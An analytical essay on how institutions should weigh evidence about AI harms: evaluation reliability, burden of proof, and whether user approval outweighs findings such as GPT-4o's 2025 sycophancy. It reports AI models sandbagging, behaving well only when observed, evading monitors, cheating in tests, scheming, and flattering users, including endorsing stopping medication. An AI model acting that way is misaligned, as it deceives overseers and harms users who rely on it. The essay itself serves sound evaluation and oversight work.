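The Supreme Court decided that general acceptance was the wrong test and sent the case back. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must check that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable. The National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) counts four suggested factors for reliability:

- whether anybody can test the theory or technique, and has done so
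- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate, together with any standards that control its use
- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it

The Court did not intend these factors as a checklist. It also told judges to examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. If the other side is unconvinced by evidence that rests on valid principles, it should normally cross-examine the expert and present its own evidence rather than have the judge exclude the testimony.

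Testability applies to AI evaluations almost unchanged. An institution can ask whether another team could repeat the test on the same version of the system and get a different answer. Known error rates matter too, but AI evaluations often lack them. The hospital's board could calculate how likely a flagged tool was to be harmful only because it knew how often the test missed harmful tools and how often it flagged harmless ones. Evaluators can measure these rates for a triage tool by checking what happened to the patients. They can't measure them for a test meant to predict a catastrophe, because they have no collection of catastrophic models to try it on. An institution that excluded every evaluation without a known error rate would therefore exclude most of the evidence about the worst risks.

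Peer review is a poor criterion for AI evaluations. GPT‑5.6 Sol went live on 9 July 2026, according to the trade news site Forkast, less than two weeks after METR published its evaluation. No journal could have reviewed the evaluation in that time. Evaluators can instead publish their methods and data so critics can check them. Wide acceptance is an even worse criterion, because the field is young and many of its methods are new. It is also easy to confuse with popularity. The Court meant acceptance by scientists in the relevant field, and a vote of the hospital's staff does not show whether the university team sampled the records properly.

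The Court's idea of *fit* may be the most useful for AI, although it is not one of the four factors. An expert on the phases of the moon can help establish whether a night was dark, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night, unless there is good evidence that a full moon makes people irrational. Similarly, a valid test of whether a model can write malicious code may reveal nothing about whether it gives good medical advice.

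The largest difference is who does the screening. A judge is supposed to have no stake in the outcome and keeps unreliable testimony from a separate jury. In a company or a public agency, the person who filters the reports may work for the team that wants to keep the system. A trial also has to end, so the Court accepted that judges would sometimes keep a genuine discovery from the jury. An institution can change a deployment decision when better evidence arrives, so it has less need to exclude early evidence.

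### When to discount and when to exclude

An evaluation can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) ran a detector on 45 simulated batches of data without any planted faults. It raised 29 alarms, apparently a false-alarm rate of 64%. But they had set up the detector for one particular level of demand, and it raised no alarms in the 15 batches at that level. All 29 alarms came from batches with higher or lower demand, a difference the detector was supposed to notice, so it was wrong to call them false alarms. In such a case the institution should restate the finding to claim only what the test measured, and then decide how much the narrower claim matters. It can exclude the finding as irrelevant if nothing remains that bears on the decision.

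A result may also fail to repeat. Suppose the university team checks another 100 records of seriously ill minority patients and finds 12 misses instead of 20. The board should combine the two samples, even though people who like the tool will prefer the second and its critics the first. Together they have 32 misses in 200 records, or 16%. That is still well above the 10% in the majority group, so the claim that the tool works less well for minority patients remains plausible. But the nurses missed 15% before the tool arrived, so the claim that it made things worse for minority patients has lost most of its support. A failure to repeat justifies giving the original result less weight, sometimes much less. Excluding it is appropriate if it came from fabricated data or from an error that the evaluators admit.

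As the triage studies showed, a difference between test conditions and real use can push a result either way, so on its own it is a reason to give the result less weight, not to dismiss it. If a model lacks the tools and memory of earlier sessions that it will have in real use, the test probably understates what it can do. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and the direction of that effect is harder to guess.

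A different problem arises when the model recognises the test. Evaluators worry about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and about models that behave well only when observed. A reassuring result then deserves less trust than a worrying one, because a model that hides its faults looks safe. METR reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being in a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT‑5.5. The newer model may suspect a test less often, or it may mention its suspicion less often.

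METR found the overt bad behaviour of GPT‑5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This argument is sensible, but if evaluators treat both good and bad behaviour as evidence of danger, no result can count in the developer's favour. Evaluators can avoid this by saying in advance what would reassure them. METR partly does so by pointing to deep access to a company's internal systems, without which it thinks nobody can tell whether a model is safe or merely evading the monitors. Alarming results can also mislead, since a model might misbehave in a test because it recognises the scenario as fictional.

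Evaluators may have interests of their own. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR tested GPT‑5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

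An evaluator's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the work and to discount results that suit the evaluator. It rarely justifies excluding the evaluator, since developers know the most about their own models and outsiders often need their help. A result that goes against the evaluator's interest deserves extra weight. For example, if OpenAI's staff had reported the cheating, few people would have suspected them of inventing it.

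### Reassuring results need the same scrutiny

All these objections apply to reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. In the police case, the forces' figures on lost leads were accepted without checks on how many of those leads were right. An institution that examines only alarming findings will keep harmful systems, even if every objection it raises is fair. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's tool runs the test ten times and reports only one result, in which there was no alarm. Even a harmful tool would produce at least one such result in 89% of these series, so the report lowers the chance of harm only from 10% to 9%. A single test without an alarm, honestly reported, would have lowered it to 2.4%.

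Equal scrutiny doesn't require an equal number of tests. If the hospital's first test raises an alarm, a second, independent test is worth running before the board withdraws the tool, because a clear result would lower the chance of harm to 16.5%, which is below the threshold. If the first test is clear, a second can't change the decision, because an alarm would only bring the chance back up to 16.5%. Retesting only after an alarm would therefore be reasonable here, provided the board adopted the rule before it saw any results and applied the same methodological standards to both kinds of result.

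Google DeepMind published a reassuring result of this kind in 2025. This was a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming while Google used it internally. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. DeepMind used evaluations to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

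In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers describe spending about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They built three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

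In the first counter-case, nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model could fail these tests because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation and chose not to act. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. The reviewers added that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, although the company had listed sandbagging as a limitation.

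To weigh the results, the reviewers asked whether each one was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. An alarm in the hospital example is eight times as likely from a harmful tool as from a harmless one, which is why it changes the board's view so much. The reviewers thought any numbers for DeepMind's evidence would be too subjective, so they didn't assign them. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the relevant abilities in these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

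The second concerns human oversight. DeepMind had assumed that employees under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, and that the same would hold for an AI system. Barrett and colleagues respond with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for 45 minutes, costing more than $460 million. Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers themselves set for severe harm. Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was mainly about deliberate scheming. Still, DeepMind's main claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, and the CrowdStrike crash shows how much damage a single change can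 do once it gets past ordinary checks.

In the third, the reviewers argue that testing a product is never enough when it could cause severe harm. Aviation and nuclear regulators also want evidence about the organisation that builds and runs the product. Safety engineers typically ask for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers say no known method can establish a probability that low by testing a system only from the outside.

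The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps for such a high-stakes decision, though they praised it as unusually clear and thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. DeepMind's defenders could reply that the reviewers held it to the wrong standard. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it as a basis for deployment. They also set out to show that the system was not safe, a method they recommend because it counteracts a safety case writer's bias towards their own argument. A decision-maker should allow for the same bias in the reviewers. But anyone can easily check several of their points, such as the nine similar tests, and these points don't depend on the reviewers' motives.

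They worried that public criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. This is a real drawback, and another exception to Good's theorem, because examining one piece of evidence closely may reduce how much evidence is published later. An institution could reduce this risk by being harsher on companies that publish nothing than on those that publish a flawed argument.

### Who has to prove what

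DeepMind took responsibility for showing that its model was safe, whereas the police left others to show that their software did harm. The threshold calculation helps explain when each arrangement makes sense. The hospital's board starts with a 10% chance of harm and withdraws the tool above 20%, so it keeps the tool unless somebody produces evidence against it. If the loss from keeping a harmful tool were 300 units instead of 100, the threshold would be 6.7%. The board would then switch the tool off unless a test found no harm, and the supplier would have to provide that test. The burden of proof moves from the evaluator to the supplier because the stakes are higher, even though the board's beliefs haven't changed.

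The practical argument for making the evaluator prove harm is strong. No developer can prove that a system will never cause any harm, and critics can raise new doubts faster than anyone can answer them. If every doubt were enough to stop a system, people would lose useful tools because of objections that later turned out to be wrong. Requiring one-in-a-billion assurance from tests alone would stop every capable AI system, however safe. Withdrawing a system can also cause harm, for example to the majority patients in the hospital, whose illnesses the tool catches more often than the nurses did.

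The argument for placing the burden of proof on the deployer is that it usually has the system, the records and the money for tests, and it chose to expose others to the risk. METR could examine GPT‑5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning before release only because OpenAI gave it access. If outsiders had to prove harm, a company could protect its product by refusing access or not keeping records. I find this argument decisive where the potential harm is severe.

 

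For most systems, splitting the burden of proof between the evaluator and the deployer works better than placing it all on one of them. The evaluator first shows that the finding deserves an answer by explaining the method, its error rate if known, and how well it suits the decision. The deployer then has to respond with its own evidence, since it can get that evidence more easily. Where the possible harm is severe, the deployer should go first and make the case for safety before release.

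## Does it count against a finding of harm that most users like the system?

How much users' approval counts against a finding of harm depends mostly on whether they would have noticed the harm. Deployers often cite approval when they have to answer such a finding. In the invented hospital, 160 of the 200 staff want to keep the triage tool unchanged. Their opinion should probably count for something, because they work with the tool every day and the university team doesn't. But they could like it for good reasons and still know nothing about the harm.

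### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh users' approval against a warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, which makes the models more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. For that month's update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

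In the usual checks before launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's prepared test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off.

That warning was vague. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

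OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The update had flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some answers users reported, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

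OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

Experienced testers probably find something slightly off in many models that turn out to be fine, so a company that blocked a launch after every such remark would release very little. OpenAI's real mistake was not finding out what the testers meant. It could have asked them for examples and then checked a few hundred conversations for flattery, which would probably have taken days rather than months.

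OpenAI also trusted the A/B test more than it should have. The company had trained the update partly to earn a thumbs-up, and thumbs-up ratings were among the test results it looked at. A model would do well on that measure whether it had learned to be more helpful or to flatter.

Users eventually helped expose the problem. OpenAI was monitoring their feedback during the two days after the release, and some users published the worst answers. A user who quotes a bad answer gives the company much more information than one who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, because other people can read the answer and judge it.

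### How much approval should change the board's mind

The university team's alarm left the hospital's board with a 47% chance that the tool is harmful, and the board should withdraw the tool if the chance is above 20%. Suppose the board now learns that most of the staff approve of the tool. By the standard rule for revising probabilities,

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × P(approval | harmful) ÷ P(approval | harmless).

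The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability that a majority approves of a harmful tool divided by the probability that it approves of a harmless one. A ratio of 1 means that approval is no evidence either way. The table shows how approval would change a 47% chance (odds of 8 to 9) in three situations.

| Situation | Chance that most staff approve, if the tool is harmful | Chance that most staff approve, if it is harmless | Chance of harm once the board knows they approve |
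|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can't see the harm | 85% | 95% | 44% |
| Staff would see the harm | 10% | 95% | 9% |
| The harmful feature is one that people enjoy | 95% | 85% | 50% |

If the staff can't see the harm, their approval is almost no evidence against it, and the board should still withdraw the tool. If they would see it, their approval lowers the chance of harm to 9%, and the board should keep the tool. For example, if the evaluators claimed that the tool froze for several minutes in every shift, but 160 of its 200 users said they were happy with it, the evaluators would probably be wrong. In such a case, the users' approval should outweigh even a competent evaluation.

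Most real cases lie between the first two rows. If the staff would approve of a harmless tool 95% of the time, their approval brings the chance of harm below 20% only if they would approve of a harmful one less than about 27% of the time. Staff who want to rely on their own approval therefore have to explain why they would probably have noticed any harm.

The staff could hardly have noticed the harm that the university team reported. About 200 minority patients a year arrive seriously ill. At the rates the team found, the tool misses 40 of them, compared with 30 for nurses working alone. Among 200 staff, those ten extra misses a year amount to one per person every 20 years. The tool also misses 90 fewer of the seriously ill majority patients, so the staff would be right to think that there were fewer mistakes than before. They would also see shorter waits. We would therefore expect them to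 approve of the tool whether or not it had become worse for minority patients.

In the third situation, approval makes harm slightly more likely. This can happen when the harm comes from the same thing that people like about the system, and sycophancy is the obvious candidate.

### Do people notice flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They first gave 11 models several thousand questions and statements about personal matters. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer of every selected post, but the models took the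 writer's side in 51% of them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after registering its analysis plans. In the first, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. The second repeated this but told some participants that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues had reported the first and third experiments, with 1,604 participants, and the team added the second for the journal.

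In the live conversations, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, up to 62% and 28%. Yet across the experiments people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and in the live conversations they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

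These ratings alone don't show that people failed to recognise the flattery, since they might have noticed and enjoyed it. But according to the preprint, participants' written impressions described the chatbot in terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them. Whether they thought the reply came from a human or a machine also made no difference to how they judged the quarrel, although they trusted the supposed human more.

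The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery. In the live conversations, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference may come from people who softened after being criticised. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

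*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which Cheng and Lee also worked on, did include a neutral chatbot. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The questions differed from those Cheng's team had asked, but the result supports the suspicion that scolding explains some of the earlier effects.

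In the main three-week experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which the researchers chose because uncritical agreement could do damage. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contacts at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change relative to the neutral group.

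These effects are small, and the one on satisfaction comes from an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes. But their size also matters for the argument about approval, because nobody would notice their social life becoming a fifth of a point less satisfying on a seven-point scale. The researchers could detect it only by comparing hundreds of people who had used different chatbots. If the effect is real, users can't confirm or refute it from their own experience, however honestly they report it.

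In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each hold three short conversations, one with each type of chatbot, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These participants were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. A company that let these users vote on which of the three versions to release would have released the sycophantic one.

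An institution shouldn't assume from these experiments that every chatbot flatters its users to the same degree. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again after adding that the user preferred the opposite. Depending on the model, between 5% and 56% of answers switched to the user's side. None of the eight commercial models, some released in 2026, switched more than 17.5% of the time. Findings about older models may therefore not apply to a current one.

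### Ratings before and after the consequences

People might rate flattery differently once they have lived with the results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked for Anthropic, looked for this in real use of the company's chatbot, Claude. They had an AI model sort 1.5 million conversations by whether each could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a conspiracy theory, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a complete message for the user to send to an ex. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

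The team then analysed a different set of conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had more thumbs-up ratings than average. In this set, approval was therefore weak evidence *for* a problem, as in the third row of the hospital table.

According to Anthropic, the pattern reversed, with positive ratings falling below the average, when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message Claude had drafted. Some users who had sent such messages wrote that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated their conversations favourably.

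This suggests that institutions should ask users for their opinion after an answer has had its consequences, not when they receive it. That may be enough to identify bad advice about a message, but it isn't enough for false beliefs, because a person who still holds the belief has no reason to complain.

These results call for caution because people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and an automated classifier decided which conversations counted as distorting. Conversations about love and health may also attract more thumbs-up ratings than conversations about spreadsheets, regardless of how good the answers are. The reversal may arise partly because a user whose message was well received has less reason to return to the same conversation and report it. Still, the result goes against Anthropic's interest, which makes the study more credible.

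The problem can also arise during training. Developers often train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and reward the chatbot according to its predictions. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had been explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it still sometimes rated the answer with more potential for distortion higher. A company that relies on such a model has already taken users' approval into account once before it asks them about the finished product.

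### Condorcet's theorem and shared blind spots

Supporters of a popular system may reply that all these arguments concern individuals, and that many people together are wiser than one. The French mathematician Condorcet gave this idea a precise form in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question that has a right answer. Each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

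P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

If each of 201 people is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. An evaluator who thinks a few experts must know better than hundreds of daily users should take this argument for the hospital staff's view seriously. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right just 8% of the time, so the theorem supports large majorities only when the typical voter has some real insight into the question.

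Independence matters just as much. Suppose a tool's effects are visible on the ward in 70% of cases, and each of 201 staff members then has an 80% chance of judging them correctly. In the other 30%, patients go home and fall ill elsewhere. Each staff member then has only a 10% chance of being right, because nearly everyone sees no problems on the ward and concludes that nothing is wrong. On average, each person is right 59% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In fact the majority is right about 70% of the time, and would be even with ten times as many staff, because nearly everyone makes the same mistake when the effects are invisible.

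Sycophantic chatbots can create a shared blind spot of this kind. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a perfectly rational person who tells a chatbot their theory and asks for evidence. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the theory, and the person thinks the examples are a fair sample, the person becomes more confident whether or not the theory is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such people, the share who hold each theory does not change, so the conversations make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

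They tested this with 557 people who had to guess the rule behind sequences of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Among participants whose chatbot showed them random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it. Only 5.9% found it using ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instruction to be agreeable, and this group also grew more confident. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, so the exact gap is uncertain. But if ordinary chatbot use makes people more confident without making them better informed, a poll of satisfied users mostly measures what they already believed.

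Condorcet's theorem also requires the voters to answer the question that the institution needs answered. The hospital's staff were choosing whether to keep or pause the tool, not judging whether it misses more minority patients. The users in OpenAI's A/B test never gave an opinion on whether the model was sycophantic. A person can vote to keep a tool because it saves an hour a day, and votes cast for that reason aren't judgements about its errors, however many there are.

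Evaluators can share a blind spot too. The GPT-4o update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, but these results meant little because none of the tests measured sycophancy. More tests with the same gap would also have missed it. An institution gains more from a second source of evidence with different blind spots, such as testers who talk to the model freely or users who report what happened a month later.

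### The case for the users

This doesn't justify evaluators in assuming that they know better than users, who know things about their own lives that researchers can't see in a transcript. When a chatbot tells somebody to leave an abusive partner, a classifier may record a distorted value judgement even though the partner really is abusive and the user is relieved that somebody finally said so. People in the live experiment who became less willing to apologise may also have had nothing to apologise for, since the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels and nobody heard the other side.

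The studies are also short and mostly measure what people say. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their intentions within minutes of the conversation, and did not check whether anybody later apologised. In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote the other person a letter that nobody would receive. Even the three-week experiment found no difference between the chatbots in general emotional well-being. A user could fairly object that researchers are calling a change in questionnaire answers a harm.

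This objection justifies giving less weight to claims about lasting damage to ordinary users, because nobody has yet followed those users for long enough. It is weaker against the narrower claim that flattery changes how people judge a quarrel, because the experiments tested that directly.

The moral argument would hold even if the harm were certain. Most people think adults have a right to eat badly, stay in bad jobs and take advice from flattering friends. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force people to do something only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good isn't a sufficient reason. A company treats its customers as children if it withdraws a chatbot because it thinks they like it too much. Withdrawing the chatbot may also harm them, since some have nobody else to talk to.

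Many users made this argument to OpenAI. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. This was not the April version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. The protests were good evidence that some people would lose something they valued, but poor evidence about whether the model harmed them, because people who had become dependent on it would protest, as would people it had served well. The number of protesters also couldn't show what the average user wanted, since users satisfied with the new model had no reason to join in.

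Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows a limit of the argument from paternalism. Mill thinks a bystander may hold back someone who is about to cross a bridge they don't know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn them. This doesn't really infringe their liberty, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. If there is time, the bystander should normally warn them and let them decide.

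By that standard, a user's approval carries most weight when the user knows about the harm and is the one who bears it. A company should usually respect the choice of somebody who understands that a chatbot tends to agree with them and wants it anyway because it is comforting after a bad day. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles would be enough, because most of their participants picked the sycophantic chatbot when given the choice. But the chatbots in that experiment had no labels, so it shows what people choose when nobody has warned them. It doesn't prove that informed adults would choose the same, and it doesn't justify giving them flattery by default.

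Users' approval counts for much less when the harm itself keeps them from noticing it. In Anthropic's data, the people who adopted false beliefs and acted on them were content with their conversations, though some of them lost money or damaged relationships. A warning may not persuade a user who trusts the chatbot more than the person giving the warning, and someone in an acute crisis may be unable to weigh it. In such cases the user hasn't made a considered choice, so a company can restrict what the system does without disrespecting one.

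The argument doesn't cover harm to third parties. The other person in the quarrel, who never gets an apology, didn't choose the chatbot or give it a thumbs-up. The problem is greater in the hospital, where the staff use the triage tool but its mistakes harm the patients. The staff's approval is good evidence that the tool makes their work easier. The board can't learn from it whether the tool is safe for minority patients, and whether the staff may accept that risk on the patients' behalf is a moral question.

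## May a majority accept a harm that has been shown?

Suppose everyone at the invented hospital now agrees that, compared with nurses working alone, the triage tool misses ten more seriously ill people a year among the 4,000 minority patients and 90 fewer among the 36,000 majority patients. The board no longer needs the staff's opinion as evidence of what the tool does. But the 160 staff who want to keep it could still say that the staff accept the finding and have decided, by four to one, that the benefit is worth the harm.

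### Who may set the acceptable risk?

The university team knows more about the tool's errors than anyone else, but that doesn't entitle it to decide. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has consented, not because the doctor is an expert. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks every reasonable point of view must be able to accept that basis. He doesn't count views such as the belief that one race should rule the others as reasonable.

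This doesn't make every majority legitimate. Estlund argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because discussion and voting have some tendency to get things right. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could toss a coin instead of holding an election, since a coin gives everybody an equal chance and costs much less. He compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts, which bind the jailer even when they are wrong, but only because a trial includes evidence, testimony and cross-examination.

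By the same reasoning, a board that excludes a safety finding before it votes weakens its claim to be obeyed. The hospital staff have the further problem that nobody asked the patients, who could reasonably reject a procedure in which only the staff vote on the patients' risk.

The economist Bryan Caplan attacked Estlund's view in an online debate at Cato Unbound. In *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he pointed out that majorities boss people around too. He argued that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mostly stops the majority from bossing consumers. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he wrote that "because I know best" seemed to him a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate, but he denied that superior knowledge alone could make a boss legitimate.

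Caplan's argument is somewhat persuasive in the hospital case, where the university team's recommendation would stop 160 staff from imposing a risk on patients. But it only shows that someone should be able to protect the patients from the staff. That could be a patients' representative or a regulator, and doesn't have to be the people who counted the misses.

*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's case against rule by the knowledgeable, argues that he has not ruled out every version of it. It also gives a more practical reason for caution about expert rule: the available options may depend on who decides, so experts might choose well but from worse options. For example, nurses might recheck patients willingly if they took part in the decision, but carelessly if it was imposed on them.

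Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), apply the democratic argument to AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over this decision, particularly for military systems, because governments have not agreed on risk thresholds.

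Their history may make the older industries look better than they were. One threshold they cite, a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power, was Starr's own recommendation, and few voters can have heard of it. Still, a legislature or a regulator can adopt, reject or later change such a number, which is probably as much control as the public ever gets over a technical limit. The public has much less control when an AI company sets its own threshold and then judges whether its model has crossed it.

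### What a majority can't decide for others

Mill worried about majorities as well as experts. In *On Liberty*, he observed that "the people" who exercise power are not always the people subject to it. He argued that a majority may want to oppress part of the community, so the community needs to guard against this as much as against any other abuse of power.

Mill's harm principle is too weak to give minority patients that protection as a firm guarantee against the majority. It allows society to use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, but it doesn't require society to prevent every harm. Mill accepted that interference sometimes does more damage than it prevents, and that a person who wins a job may legitimately disappoint the other candidates. He also based the principle on utility, "in the largest sense", and declined to rely on abstract rights.

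Many philosophers describe rights as trumps over the preferences of the majority. If minority patients have a right not to bear this risk, it doesn't matter how many staff vote for the tool. But nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, so an unqualified right against risk would make all driving wrong, including driving an ambulance.

In *Two Conceptions of Rights*, Brink (2024) describes a more modest conception, on which rights are weighty reasons that often settle a question but are sometimes outweighed. This suits risk better because it allows an ambulance to drive even though it puts other road users at some risk. But it also removes some of the protection that rights give against the majority, since somebody has to judge whether the other reasons are strong enough, and that may be the majority itself.

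Mill's defence of free discussion also limits the majority. He thought people could justifiably act on an opinion only if others remained free to prove it wrong. So even if a majority may accept a harm, it may not suppress the report that describes the harm.

### Can experts find the facts and leave the values to others?

An obvious compromise is to let experts determine how large a risk is and let others decide whether to accept it. The classic version comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which Congress requested after disputes over saccharin, asbestos and other substances. The Council distinguished *risk assessment*, which uses the available facts to describe a hazard's health effects, from *risk management*, which weighs the possible responses along with economic, social and political concerns. For a chemical, assessors establish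 whether it causes an illness, how the chance of illness rises with the dose, how much exposure people have, and how large the resulting risk is. By the time the Council published *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), current practice followed the scheme of the earlier report, often called the Red Book.

In the hospital, this would mean that the university team reports the 20 misses and the board decides whether to tolerate them. The team could not order the board to withdraw the tool, but it would still report 20 misses even if the staff voted for a lower number.

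The philosopher Richard Rudner had already questioned this kind of division in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the evidence must be stronger when a mistake would be worse. People rightly want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

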